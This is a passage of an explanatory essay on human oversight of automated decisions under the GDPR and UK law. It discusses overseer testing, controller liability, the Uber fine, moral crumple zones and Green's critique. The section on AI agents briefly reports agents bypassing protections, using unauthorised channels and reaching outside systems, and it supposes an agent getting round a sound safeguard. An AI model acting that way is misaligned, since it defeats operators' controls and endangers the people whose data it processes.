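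The safest method is to use fictional files or altered copies of closed ones, and to make it technically impossible for the software to carry out a decision on them. Closed files still contain personal data, so the office should remove names and other identifying details and use no more files than it needs. It has to remove these details carefully, because an overseer who sees obvious gaps would recognise the file as a test. Testing also makes real claimants wait longer, since 100 test files at six minutes each take ten hours of working time.

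Overseers also deserve some protection. An employer can tell them that tests take place without saying which files are tests, and use the results mainly to improve the work. If employers discipline overseers for missed errors, overseers will start to reject anything unusual. They will catch a larger share of errors but also reject more correct decisions.

### Decisions made before the output appears

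Blind decisions, which the overseer makes before seeing the system's output, are a safeguard, but a controller can also use them on a sample of cases to test oversight. Each sampled case then has three answers: the overseer's first answer, the system's answer, and the overseer's final answer after seeing both. If someone later establishes the right answer, the controller can count how often the overseer changed a right answer to a wrong one and how often she changed a wrong answer to the right one, as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists.

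If the controller doesn't know the correct decision in each case, it can measure only how much the system's output influences the overseer. An overseer who disagrees with the system in 15% of the cases she decides without seeing its output, but overrides it in 1% of ordinary cases, is clearly deferring to it. The controller still can't tell whether she should, because the system may be right in most of the disagreements.

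If the system's error rate is 5%, blind decisions on 500 random claims would include only about 25 system errors. At a detection rate of 80%, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, twice that of 100 seeded files. Deciding before seeing the system's output probably also makes the overseer more careful than usual. However, the errors are real and occur in their natural proportion, and the claimants get an extra assessment rather than a false one.

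### A second reviewer

If two people check the same files separately, their results can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose two overseers review the same 2,000 claims. One finds 60 wrong outputs and her colleague finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The first overseer therefore caught 30 of her colleague's 50, or 60%. If she also caught 60% of all the errors, her 60 imply a total of about 100. Together the two found 80, so they missed about 20. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of animal populations from repeated captures.

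The calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. In practice, both will miss an error that the file does not reveal, such as an illness the claimant never mentioned. If there were 50 more errors of that kind, the overseer's real detection rate would be 60 out of 150, or 40%. The method therefore tends to overstate the detection rate of reviewers who share the same training and files.

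The AEPD recommends continuous review of the decision process because overseers may rarely question automated decisions. It says that some cases may need more than one supervisor, and that the review should include assurances about the overseer's diligence. A second reviewer should not see the overseer's decision, and ideally not the system's output either. Otherwise, agreement between the two may only show that both deferred to the same score.

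### Appeals and logs

Successful appeals reveal errors, often ones that no file review could find, because the data subject supplies the missing facts. But they don't show how common such errors are. Ten successful appeals could mean that the office made ten mistakes, or that it made 200 and most people gave up. Similarly, a fall in appeals could mean that the office made fewer mistakes or that more people gave up. The office would learn more by phoning a random sample of the people it refused, whether or not they complained, and asking what the file had left out.

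Logs can show that a review did not happen. If an overseer approved a 40-page file in eight seconds without opening any document, she did not assess it. A long viewing time is weaker evidence that she did, because she may have left the file open while doing something else. A useful log records the system's original output, any answers someone changed afterwards, the documents the overseer opened, and her decision with its reasons. Recording the original output is especially important where staff can re-enter data, as with VioGén-2. Such logs also help a controller meet its duty to keep proof of compliance.

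### What a sample can detect

The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate, which would mean auditing 1,000 of the 10,000 claims. Under the checklist, the sample should include different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals. If auditors could recognise every error, they would find about 54 in the careless overseer's sample and 14 in the careful one's. The estimated final error rates would be 5.4% and 1.4%, with margins of error of about 1.3 and 0.7 percentage points, so the two overseers would be easy to tell apart.

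Auditors can also estimate the detection rate from a sample, without seeding any errors. The careful overseer made 438 overrides, and auditors who read them all would find 400 correct. They would then sample 1,000 of the 9,562 cases in which she agreed with the system and find about 10 errors, which suggests about 100 across all 9,562. She therefore caught about 400 of 500 errors, or 80%. With this sample, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 71% and 91%, so the method is nearly as precise as using 100 seeded files, and it puts nobody at risk.

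The number of files sampled matters more than the percentage. An office that makes 300 decisions a year would sample 30. Even with the careless overseer's error rate, the sample would have nearly a one in five chance of containing no errors, and the office might conclude that everything was fine.

Rare faults are harder to find. If a fault affects 20 of the 10,000 claimants, a random 10% sample has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of missing all of them. There is a 39% chance that it will include at most one, which an auditor could mistake for an isolated slip. If the fault affects five people, the chance of missing them all rises to 59%. Auditors can improve the odds by taking extra files from small groups, refusals and outputs the system scored as highly confident, as long as they correct for this oversampling when they calculate the overall error rate.

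Sampling measures oversight but cannot replace it. When auditors find 14 of the careful overseer's 138 remaining errors, the other 124 people still have a wrong decision, and nobody knows who they are. If no overseer had looked at the claims, the 9,000 people outside the sample would have had no human check at all, which is why the ICO does not accept spot checks as meaningful involvement in every decision. The sample helps people outside it only if the office looks for the cause of each error and searches all its files for the same fault.

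### Quality and activity in the EDPS checklist

The checklist that the EDPS published in May 2026 for EU institutions contains many of these measures. It is a self-assessment tool, not a formal test of compliance. It mixes measures of how well people oversee a system with measures of how busy they are, so a controller could tick every box even if its overseers were busy but did little to oversee the system well.

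| Measure in the checklist | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Error detection rate | Quality, if someone knows which outputs were wrong |
| Override frequency | Activity only |
| Effect of oversight on the quality of decisions | Quality, but the checklist does not say how to measure it |
| Recording and analysing every override | Quality, if someone judges whether each override was right; missed errors stay hidden |
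| Anomaly injections, with accuracy and speed | Quality for accuracy, activity for speed |
| Testing operators without the system | Quality of their own judgment, not of their oversight |
| Agreement between operators | Consistency; two people who approve everything agree perfectly |
| Average reaction time | Activity; a fast response may be skilled or thoughtless |
| Audits of sampled logs | Quality if auditors decide the case afresh, activity if they only check that the record is complete |
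| Appeals and feedback from the people affected | Quality, but only for those who respond |
| Training, workload limits and rotation | Neither; these are conditions for good oversight |

The checklist's examples of performance indicators do not include the wrongful override rate, although a controller could calculate it from the analysis of overrides. Without that rate, the error detection rate is misleading, because an overseer who rejected every output would detect 100% of the errors but also overturn every correct decision.

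Override frequency is difficult to interpret even as a warning sign. Few overrides may mean that overseers are rubber-stamping decisions, while many may mean that the system is bad. The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be in production. A manager needs to know the system's error rate to tell whether either is a problem.

The checklist also recommends including the effect of oversight in the organisation's performance indicators and reporting the figures to management. This gives managers a reason to care about oversight, but turning override frequency into a target would do harm. If managers expected overseers to override 5% of the 10,000 claims, a busy overseer could meet the target, with an agreement rate of 95%, by picking claims at random. She would correct 25 wrong outputs but make 475 correct ones wrong, leaving 950 errors instead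 of 500.

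## Why the organisation remains accountable

Suppose a loan officer confirms 300 automated refusals without opening the files, although the bank's written rules require her to read every one. An audit later finds that some of the applicants qualified for loans. The officer broke the rules, but the bank is accountable for the refusals under data protection law. The bank is the controller because it decided to score applicants and chose how to do it, and it remains the controller after it appoints an overseer. The EDPS warns that organisations should not add a human to a decision process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

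### What the GDPR asks of a controller with an overseer

Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for complying with the regulation's basic principles, such as fairness and accuracy, and for being able to prove it. Under Article 24, the controller must take technical and organisational measures suited to the risk, and update them when necessary. Recital 74 adds that it should be able to demonstrate that the measures are effective. Councils increasingly name an officer as the "human-in-the-loop" for an AI system, according to *Humans in the Loop*, an article from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI). The appointment proves that a measure exists, but to show that it works, a council also needs evidence such as the share of known errors the officer catches.

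Article 25 requires the controller to build in safeguards both when it decides how to process the data and during the processing. Before the system goes live, a bank therefore has to settle the caseload, the override function and the order in which information appears. It may consider cost, the state of the art and the risks to people, so it need not hire two officers for every application. A review procedure that its planned staffing could never have supported would be harder to defend.

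The impact assessment that Article 35 requires for high-risk processing usually lists human review among the measures that reduce the risk. Levitina, in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024), argues that the assessment should also cover what the job demands of the reviewers and how well they do it. She acknowledges that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for human decisions, so her proposal goes further than the text. But a bank that tells a regulator that human review prevents wrongful refusals should be able to say how many it prevents. Levitina adds that a controller needs rules on its reviewers even if it believes its decisions are not solely automated, because it relies on the review to justify that belief.

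Article 29 allows employees to handle personal data only on the controller's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. An overseer can still be independent under this rule, because a bank can instruct its officer to decide each case on its merits and to override the score whenever she thinks it is wrong. Article 32(4), part of the rules on data security, also obliges the controller to take steps to ensure that staff follow its instructions. An officer cannot follow an instruction to read every 40-page file if the bank allows her only two minutes for each.

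If a controller breaches the GDPR, the people it harmed can claim compensation under Article 82, and data protection authorities can impose fines under Article 83. The maximum fine for a missing impact assessment or a failure to build in safeguards is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a breach of the basic principles or of Article 22, the maximum is €20 million or 4%. Each member state decides whether authorities may fine public bodies, so in some countries a benefits office may face only orders, reprimands and compensation claims.

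### When the controller blames an employee

Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) deal with controllers whose staff are at fault. In the first, a German lawyer was a client of juris, a company that runs a legal database. In November 2018 he told it in writing to stop using his data for marketing, apart from some newsletters. He received two advertising leaflets addressed to him in January 2019. He complained again, received another in May, and sued for compensation.

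The company replied that it had a system for handling objections. It blamed the delay on an employee who had not followed instructions, or on the excessive effort of acting on his objections. Article 82(3) exempts a controller from liability if it can show it was "not in any way responsible" for what caused the damage. The German court asked whether an employee's error was enough for this exemption.

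In *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), case C-741/21, the CJEU held that a controller cannot escape liability simply by pointing to an employee's negligence. The court reasoned that employees may process personal data only on the controller's instructions, and that the controller must make sure they apply those instructions correctly. To be exempt, the controller must prove that there is no causal link between any breach of its own duties and the damage. The court added that a more generous exemption would undermine the right to compensation.

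The bank in the opening example would therefore gain little by producing its written rules. It would have to show that its own arrangements had nothing to do with the unread files, for instance that the officer had enough time and that somebody checked whether she was reading them. A controller with good arrangements might qualify for the exemption if an officer had deliberately faked her reviews, but the court wants it kept within strict limits.

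The judgment does not make it easy to win compensation. An applicant must prove that the controller infringed the GDPR, that he suffered damage and that the infringement caused it. The damage need not be serious, and losing control of one's data for a short time can be enough. However, a court may not increase the award because the controller behaved badly or infringed the GDPR repeatedly. A wrong decision is also not always an infringement, because the GDPR does not guarantee correct decisions. If the officer had read the file carefully but misjudged the applicant, the applicant might have no claim under the GDPR.

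### Fining a company without finding the culprit

Deutsche Wohnen, a German property group with about 163,000 homes, kept tenants' identity documents, tax records and health insurance data in an electronic archive. When the Berlin data protection authority told the company to erase documents it no longer needed, the company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons. In October 2019 the authority fined it €14,385,000 and imposed 15 smaller fines for keeping individual tenants' data.

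A Berlin court overturned the decision. It interpreted German law as allowing an authority to fine a company only after attributing the offence to an identified representative of the company or member of its governing bodies. A higher court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR allowed such a condition.

In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), case C-807/21, the CJEU held that national law may not require an authority to identify the person responsible for an infringement before fining a company, because this would weaken the fines and make them differ between countries. The GDPR defines a controller as whoever determines the purposes and means of processing, and makes no distinction between people and companies. A company is therefore liable for infringements by its directors and managers, and by "any other person acting in the course of the business" on its behalf.

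The court held that an authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement, although several governments had argued against requiring fault. The threshold is fairly low, because it is enough that the controller "could not be unaware" that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew it was breaking the GDPR. Its management need not have acted or even known about the conduct.

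If 40 caseworkers share a queue and nobody can tell who approved which claims unread, the data protection authority can still fine the office, provided national law allows fines on public bodies. Senior managers cannot defend the office by saying they did not know. Official guidelines have treated token reviews as insufficient since 2018, so an employer that allows two minutes for a decision that used to take 15 would probably struggle to argue that it could not have known better.

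| | Compensation (Article 82) | Fine (Article 83) |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The person harmed | The data protection authority |
| Purpose | To make good the damage | Mainly to punish and deter |
| Fault | Presumed, unless the controller proves it was not responsible | The authority must establish intent or negligence |
| An employee's failure | Does not by itself excuse the controller | Can make the controller liable without anyone naming the employee |
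| Amount | The damage actually suffered | Up to €20 million or 4% of the whole group's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Both judgments came after Brexit, so they do not bind British courts, but judges may consider them when interpreting the similar articles of the UK GDPR.

### Uber's €825 million fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began in France in 2020, when a human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

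Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and passenger ratings. It temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Drivers with low ratings also lost access temporarily, and those whose ratings stayed low lost it permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, dates these events to between 2018 and 2022, whereas DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) dates them from 2020.

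The authority found two kinds of infringement. First, the deactivations were solely automated decisions with significant effects, made in what the CNIL describes as the "complete absence of human intervention". Second, Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions. PPC Land explains that drivers were entitled to meaningful information about the system's logic and consequences, which a message saying their account was inactive does not provide. The authority says Uber has since stopped the conduct.

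Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that its policies include human review, and that drivers can dispute a suspension. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, although DutchNews reports only that it no longer automates them. The company said few drivers were affected and that 126 in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

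Dividing the fine by those 126 drivers gives about €6.5 million each, but that count covers only one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, which PPC Land puts at about €44.5 billion. The 4% limit would therefore be €1.78 billion, and the fine is a little under half of that. None of the fine goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing a class action on their behalf, in which they will have to prove their losses. Lost fares should be easier to prove than most kinds of damage from data processing.

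The authority found that nobody had looked at the deactivations before they took effect, so it did not need to decide how good a human review has to be, or whether a hurried glance or an untrained reviewer would have been enough. The Amsterdam judgment of 2023, which dismissed Uber's reviews of other drivers as symbolic, is the better guide to that question. If Uber proves on appeal that employees took part in the permanent deactivations, the court may have to decide whether their involvement was meaningful.

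"These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," said Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair. The authority evidently did not think it was enough to let drivers dispute a suspension afterwards, which is understandable, since they could not work in the meantime.

### Moral crumple zones

The authority found that no human had overseen Uber's deactivations, so no overseer could be blamed for them. When a system does have an overseer, people tend to blame her for more than she controlled. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

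One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. Control room operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

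The operators made mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks that the blocked pipe was causing problems and chose not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. A presidential commission described these wider problems but still wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident.

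The design of a system and media reports of accidents can direct blame at operators without anyone intending it, and Elish does not claim that anyone planned this. The same could easily happen in a benefits office. If the office blames a wrongful refusal on "a caseworker's error", it has no reason to change the two-minute target, and the next caseworker will probably make the same mistake. Only the organisation can change the target, which is a practical reason to hold it accountable.

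The GDPR only partly protects overseers from taking the blame for failures of a system they have little control over. It directs claims and fines at the controller, but does not stop the controller from disciplining overseers or naming them to the press.

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) focuses more on why the person is there at all. He uses the term quasi-automation for a process that is automated except for a human who rubber-stamps the results. His examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and content moderation on social media. A border guard who has seconds to act on a computer's alert formally decides to search a traveller, but the computer has in effect chosen whom to search.

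Quasi-automation can let an organisation claim that a human made the decision, so that the special rules on automated decisions do not apply, and it gives the organisation somebody to blame if the decision is wrong. Under EU data protection law, regulators treat rubber-stamped decisions as solely automated, and after the juris judgment a controller cannot avoid paying compensation by relying on the rubber-stamper's negligence. But someone has to show that the review was not meaningful, and the data subject rarely has the evidence.

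### When it is fair to blame the overseer

An overseer deserves blame if she takes bribes to approve loans, rejects applicants because of their race, or invents notes of reviews she never carried out. Better software or more time would not have changed her intentions. The anti-corruption findings against two Robodebt officials also concerned deliberate deception.

If an overseer at a bank uses personal data for her own purposes, such as looking up a former partner's finances, she may also be liable herself. The CJEU noted in Deutsche Wohnen that a person who influences processing for her own purposes, and so helps to determine its purposes and means, can be a controller. The bank would still have to explain why she had access to the data.

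Carelessness is harder to judge. On the philosophical view described earlier, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An officer meets all three conditions if she has 15 minutes per file, good information and a supportive manager, but approves everything unread so that she can go home early. An officer with two minutes per file does not, even if the two officers' logs look the same.

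Comparing an officer with her colleagues can help show who is responsible for a rushed review. If she approves files in eight seconds while the other 39 officers take ten minutes, the cause is probably something to do with her. If all 40 take eight seconds, the cause is probably their working conditions, and the manager who set the target is more to blame than any of them. The comparison is not conclusive, since one officer may have been given the longest files or the least training, but it is a better start than asking whose name is on the decision.

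The controller remains just as liable even when the overseer deserves the blame. The bank may be right to dismiss the officer who went home early, but the applicants she refused can still claim against the bank.

### Systems bought from a supplier

Most banks and councils buy their systems, but they remain accountable under the GDPR if they determine the purposes and means of the processing. A bank that uses a scoring product to choose its borrowers does this, whoever wrote the code. It remains accountable even though the supplier knows more about the model's faults and the bank may feel that the supplier should answer for a bad score.

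The supplier's legal role depends on what it does with the data. If the bank runs the software on its own computers and the supplier never handles applicants' data, the supplier is neither a controller nor a processor of those data. If the supplier runs the software for the bank, it is a processor (an organisation that handles personal data on a controller's behalf) and has some duties of its own. If it also uses the applicants' data to improve its products for other customers, it is probably a controller for that use. Since the SCHUFA judgment, an agency that calculates a score on which lenders rely heavily may itself be making the automated decision.

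In case C-683/21, a Lithuanian health authority had asked a company to develop a Covid-19 app. The CJEU held that an organisation that commissions an app and helps to determine the purposes and means of its processing can be the controller even if it never handles any data itself. A supervisory authority can also fine a controller for what its processor does on its behalf, unless the processor uses the data for its own purposes, in a way incompatible with the controller's arrangements, or in a way to which the controller cannot reasonably be taken to have agreed.

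A contract with the supplier cannot remove these duties, because the applicant is not a party to it, but it can determine who ultimately bears the cost. If the bank and its processor are both responsible for the same damage, Article 82 lets the applicant claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. A bank with a good indemnity clause may therefore lose no money over a faulty score, though it still has to deal with the claim and correct the decision.

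The buyer's main difficulty is getting enough information to fulfil its duties. A council that relies on a supplier's platform may be using inputs it does not understand and cannot easily examine. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns that an authority may struggle to defend its decisions if it cannot explain where key inputs come from or how good they are.

A buyer has most influence over the supplier before it signs the contract. It can ask for error rates for different groups, a list of the inputs that matter most, notice of every update, full logs and a way to stop the system. It should also test the product on its own past cases, because a model that works well for one bank's customers may work badly for another's. If the supplier refuses to provide what overseers need, the buyer can choose another product. A small council with only one available supplier has little choice, but the law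 makes no exception for it, and its weak bargaining position does not reduce the risk to the people affected by its decisions.

Buyers should find it easier to get information once the AI Act's design duties for suppliers of high-risk systems apply, but they will still have their own duties under the GDPR.

### The British official who signs a recommendation

British data protection law still leaves a gap when human review is good enough to count as meaningful. The safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, such as the right to contest a decision, then do not apply, even if an AI recommendation strongly influenced the official.

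In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2 December 2026), Huq argues that an older rule of public law fills part of this gap. The rule comes from a 1970s dispute in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools, which meant choosing pupils for them before the school year began. The education secretary doubted that it could do this in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to follow the previous council's plan. The House of Lords examined whether he had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. In Lord Diplock's view, the education secretary had not, because he had never established whether the council could manage without the teachers.

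Public authorities have a duty to make reasonable inquiries. Huq argues that when an AI system materially influences a decision, the authority must inquire into the system as well as the individual case. A housing officer who signs the system's recommendation to refuse a family housing would need reason to believe that the system is suitable for such decisions and reliable enough. How much the authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system.

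The officer would not have to test the model herself. The duty belongs to the authority, which could have specialists test the model once and tell every officer what they found. But the authority could not rely on her signature alone, because a signature does not show that anyone had a reason to trust the recommendation.

The test is lenient because the authority decides which inquiries to make, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought them sufficient. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this is enough for AI and suggests stricter review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority depends on a system, the more central information about its reliability becomes. He may be right in extreme cases, such as a council that never tested its system. It is less clear that a court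 would call a council irrational for trusting a supplier's accuracy figures, which is probably a more common failing.

Huq's article is an argument about what the law requires, and courts may not adopt it. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) had already considered how judges could deal with an "official in the loop" who defers to a machine. The duty binds only public bodies, so a customer refused by a bank could not rely on it. A claimant who wins normally gets a fresh decision rather than compensation, and the authority may reach the same result after better inquiries.

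### AI agents

An organisation remains accountable for how its AI agent processes personal data, even though the agent carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. A recruitment agent, for example, might search for information about 1,000 applicants, write to some of them and reject the others within an hour. No overseer could review each step, and the employer may not know in advance which websites the agent will visit or what data it will collect.

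On 8 October 2026, Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). The ICO was responding to reports that agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026).

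JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* summarises a January report in which the ICO reasoned that organisations can, for the foreseeable future, control which actions an agent may take and what information it can access. The employer in the example chose to let its agent search the web and send rejections, but could have limited it to reading applications. On this view, an overseer's most important work is deciding, before the agent starts, what it may do without her approval. She would still need to review each rejection before it took effect if the employer wanted to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions.

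On the day of Nevinson's statement, the ICO published a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that it covers security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and lawful processing, and that who counts as the controller is among the open issues. For example, if the recruitment agent passes applicants' data to another company's agent, both companies may be controllers, or one may be working for the other. The call for evidence is not binding, but the answers will inform the statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

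Existing EU case law tends to support Nevinson's statement. A controller cannot excuse itself by saying that an employee ignored its instructions, so it probably cannot excuse itself by saying that its software did. It could still avoid a fine if it had not been negligent, for instance if its agent got round a sound safeguard in a way no expert had foreseen. Regulators have now publicised cases of agents getting round safeguards, so fewer companies will be able to claim they were surprised.

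## Whether lawmakers should rely on human oversight at all

A controller is responsible for its decisions whether or not a person checks them, so lawmakers could drop the human check and regulate the controller and its system directly. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, partly supports this approach. He wants governments to stop assuming that a human check makes a risky system acceptable, but he does not want machines to decide everything.

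### Green's two objections

Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by the kind of human involvement they call for.

| What the document asks | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on solely automated decisions, as in the GDPR | 20 | A nominal human is enough to escape the letter of the rule |
| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
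| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to achieve |

His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require. He cites the research on automation bias and bad overrides, as well as simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which risk scores led judges, law students and lay people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. Seeing a score could therefore change the sentence a judge gives even if she disagrees with the score.

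His second objection is that a check that does not work makes a flawed system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because courts have no reason to use a score unless it may change some sentences, and in that case they need to know whether it is good enough.

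Human oversight also gives managers someone to blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators may have been careless, but they did not choose the tool, which the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

The second objection is more convincing. Green surveyed the policies systematically but did not do the same for the experimental studies, several of which he co-wrote. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues only partly supports him, because it found that combining people with AI helped where people outperformed the AI. Green himself mentions a child welfare hotline where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The evidence gives lawmakers reason not to assume that oversight works, without showing that it cannot.

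A field trial would test Green's first claim properly. An organisation would randomly assign cases to the system alone or to the system with a trained overseer who has enough time and real authority. If the overseers made no difference to the errors, Green would have a much stronger case. In the EU, people in the first group would receive solely automated decisions, so the trial would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. British controllers can now run such a trial more easily.

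### Approving the system before anyone uses it

Green proposes that an agency justify a high-stakes system in writing before adopting it, starting with whether the use is acceptable at all. He would ban police facial recognition, for example, no matter how accurate it became. Better oversight could even do harm in such a case by making an unjust system harder to oppose.

For permitted uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, transparent tests, the decision should rest mainly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement could make it worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and they use the algorithm only if research shows that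 it improves their decisions.

The agency would also have to test people and the algorithm together, first with lay people and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would then review the report. Green bases this proposal on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments publish a report on any surveillance technology and need the city council's approval to use it.

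Tests with lay people are inexpensive to run but may mislead, because automation bias may be weaker among experts doing familiar tasks. Public review also depends on honest reports. For example, the Robodebt proposal reached a Cabinet committee with no mention of income averaging. Banks and employers have no elected council to approve their systems, so a regulator would have to do so.

Green criticises human oversight rules for lacking evidence, but he gives no figures showing that prior approval reduces harm. Researchers could compare cities that adopted prior-approval ordinances with similar cities that did not, and count wrongful decisions and the systems that departments withdrew or changed.

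### Keeping the human check as one safeguard among several

The EDPS accepts much of this criticism. It cites Green when it recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, and it would reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright. It still regards human oversight as one of several complementary measures.

It makes sense to combine safeguards because they catch different errors. Testing before deployment can show that a benefits system is wrong in 5% of cases, but it cannot predict that somebody will later mistype a particular claimant's income. A caseworker may notice the typing error but miss a bias that affects thousands of files. However, organisations may use any one safeguard as an excuse to neglect the others. The EDPS warns that they may skip thorough testing because they expect people to catch the faults. Its position would gain support if overseers still reduced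 errors in rigorously tested systems, and if organisations with overseers tested their systems as thoroughly as those without.

Lazcoz and de Hert treat human intervention mainly as part of the controller's accountability. It lets people influence decisions about themselves, but it also stops the controller from abdicating its responsibility. The controller must therefore be able to show that its overseers make the processing more lawful, fair and accurate. Nobody can tell from one approval whether the overseer agreed with the system or merely deferred to it, so the controller has to examine the pattern across many decisions. It can do this in its data protection impact assessment.

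If the assessment shows that overseers routinely apply the system's outputs, the controller must try another way of combining people and machine. If no combination works, the decisions are solely automated and the GDPR prohibits them unless an exception applies. This partly answers Green, because a failed check would then count against the system instead of legitimising it.

The approach is weakest where controllers assess themselves, as most do, because few will volunteer that their own human reviews are worthless. Publishing the results, as Green proposes for public agencies, would help. The approach would look sound if assessments regularly led controllers to redesign or abandon their reviews, and errors then fell. Lazcoz and de Hert favour trial and error, and accept that the GDPR will need other remedies if meaningful intervention proves impossible.

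### A person who can recognise an exception

Some arguments for human decisions do not depend on humans making fewer errors. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. A statistical model generalises by design, so it gives two applicants with the same data the same score, however detailed the data are, whereas a caseworker can ask about something that nobody recorded.

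*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) connects this with human dignity. Fully automated systems usually judge a person only by group statistics, without considering further information about them, which puts efficiency ahead of recognition of the individual. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) concludes that humans should make the final decision, or at least review it, in areas such as credit, healthcare, employment and criminal justice.

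Binns identifies two difficulties. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and using human judgment unevenly can itself be unfair. If a benefits office makes exceptions for claimants who explain themselves well, those who cannot will do worse. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that no jurisdiction has defined such a right precisely. Dignity alone is not enough to define it. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) is sympathetic to the idea but argues that a right to dignity is too abstract to apply without something more specific.

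The dignity argument is hard to defend when human hearings make decisions less accurate. If hearings raised the share of wrongful refusals from 2% to 3%, some applicants might still prefer to be heard, but one more in every hundred would lose a loan they should have had. Defenders of the argument have to say how large a loss they would accept. The argument also does not justify two-minute reviews, since a caseworker who does not read a file cannot recognise what is unusual about it. It would be most persuasive if hearings often revealed relevant facts that the system lacked, and did so as often for people who present their case badly as for those who present it well.

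### Allowing automation with rights to challenge it

A third option is to let controllers automate more decisions but give people the right to be informed about those decisions, challenge them and have a human review them. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the British reform as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

The UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act enactment impact assessment* gives general reasons for the Act as a whole, such as the safe development of new uses of data and better public services. A more specific argument is that reviewers can spend longer on each case if they review only the decisions people challenge. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a week. Reviewing every claim for six minutes would take 1,000 hours. If the office reviewed only the 300 automated decisions that claimants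 challenged, it could spend a full hour on each and hear from the claimant, and the work would take 300 hours. But the other 9,700 people would get no human check, and some of them will have a wrong decision and no idea how to challenge it.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) points out that councils that automate decisions must still comply with equality law, administrative law and the general data protection principles. It adds that the duty to explain a decision's logic and consequences may hinder widespread automation. That may be a good thing, because people would struggle to contest a decision that the council cannot explain.

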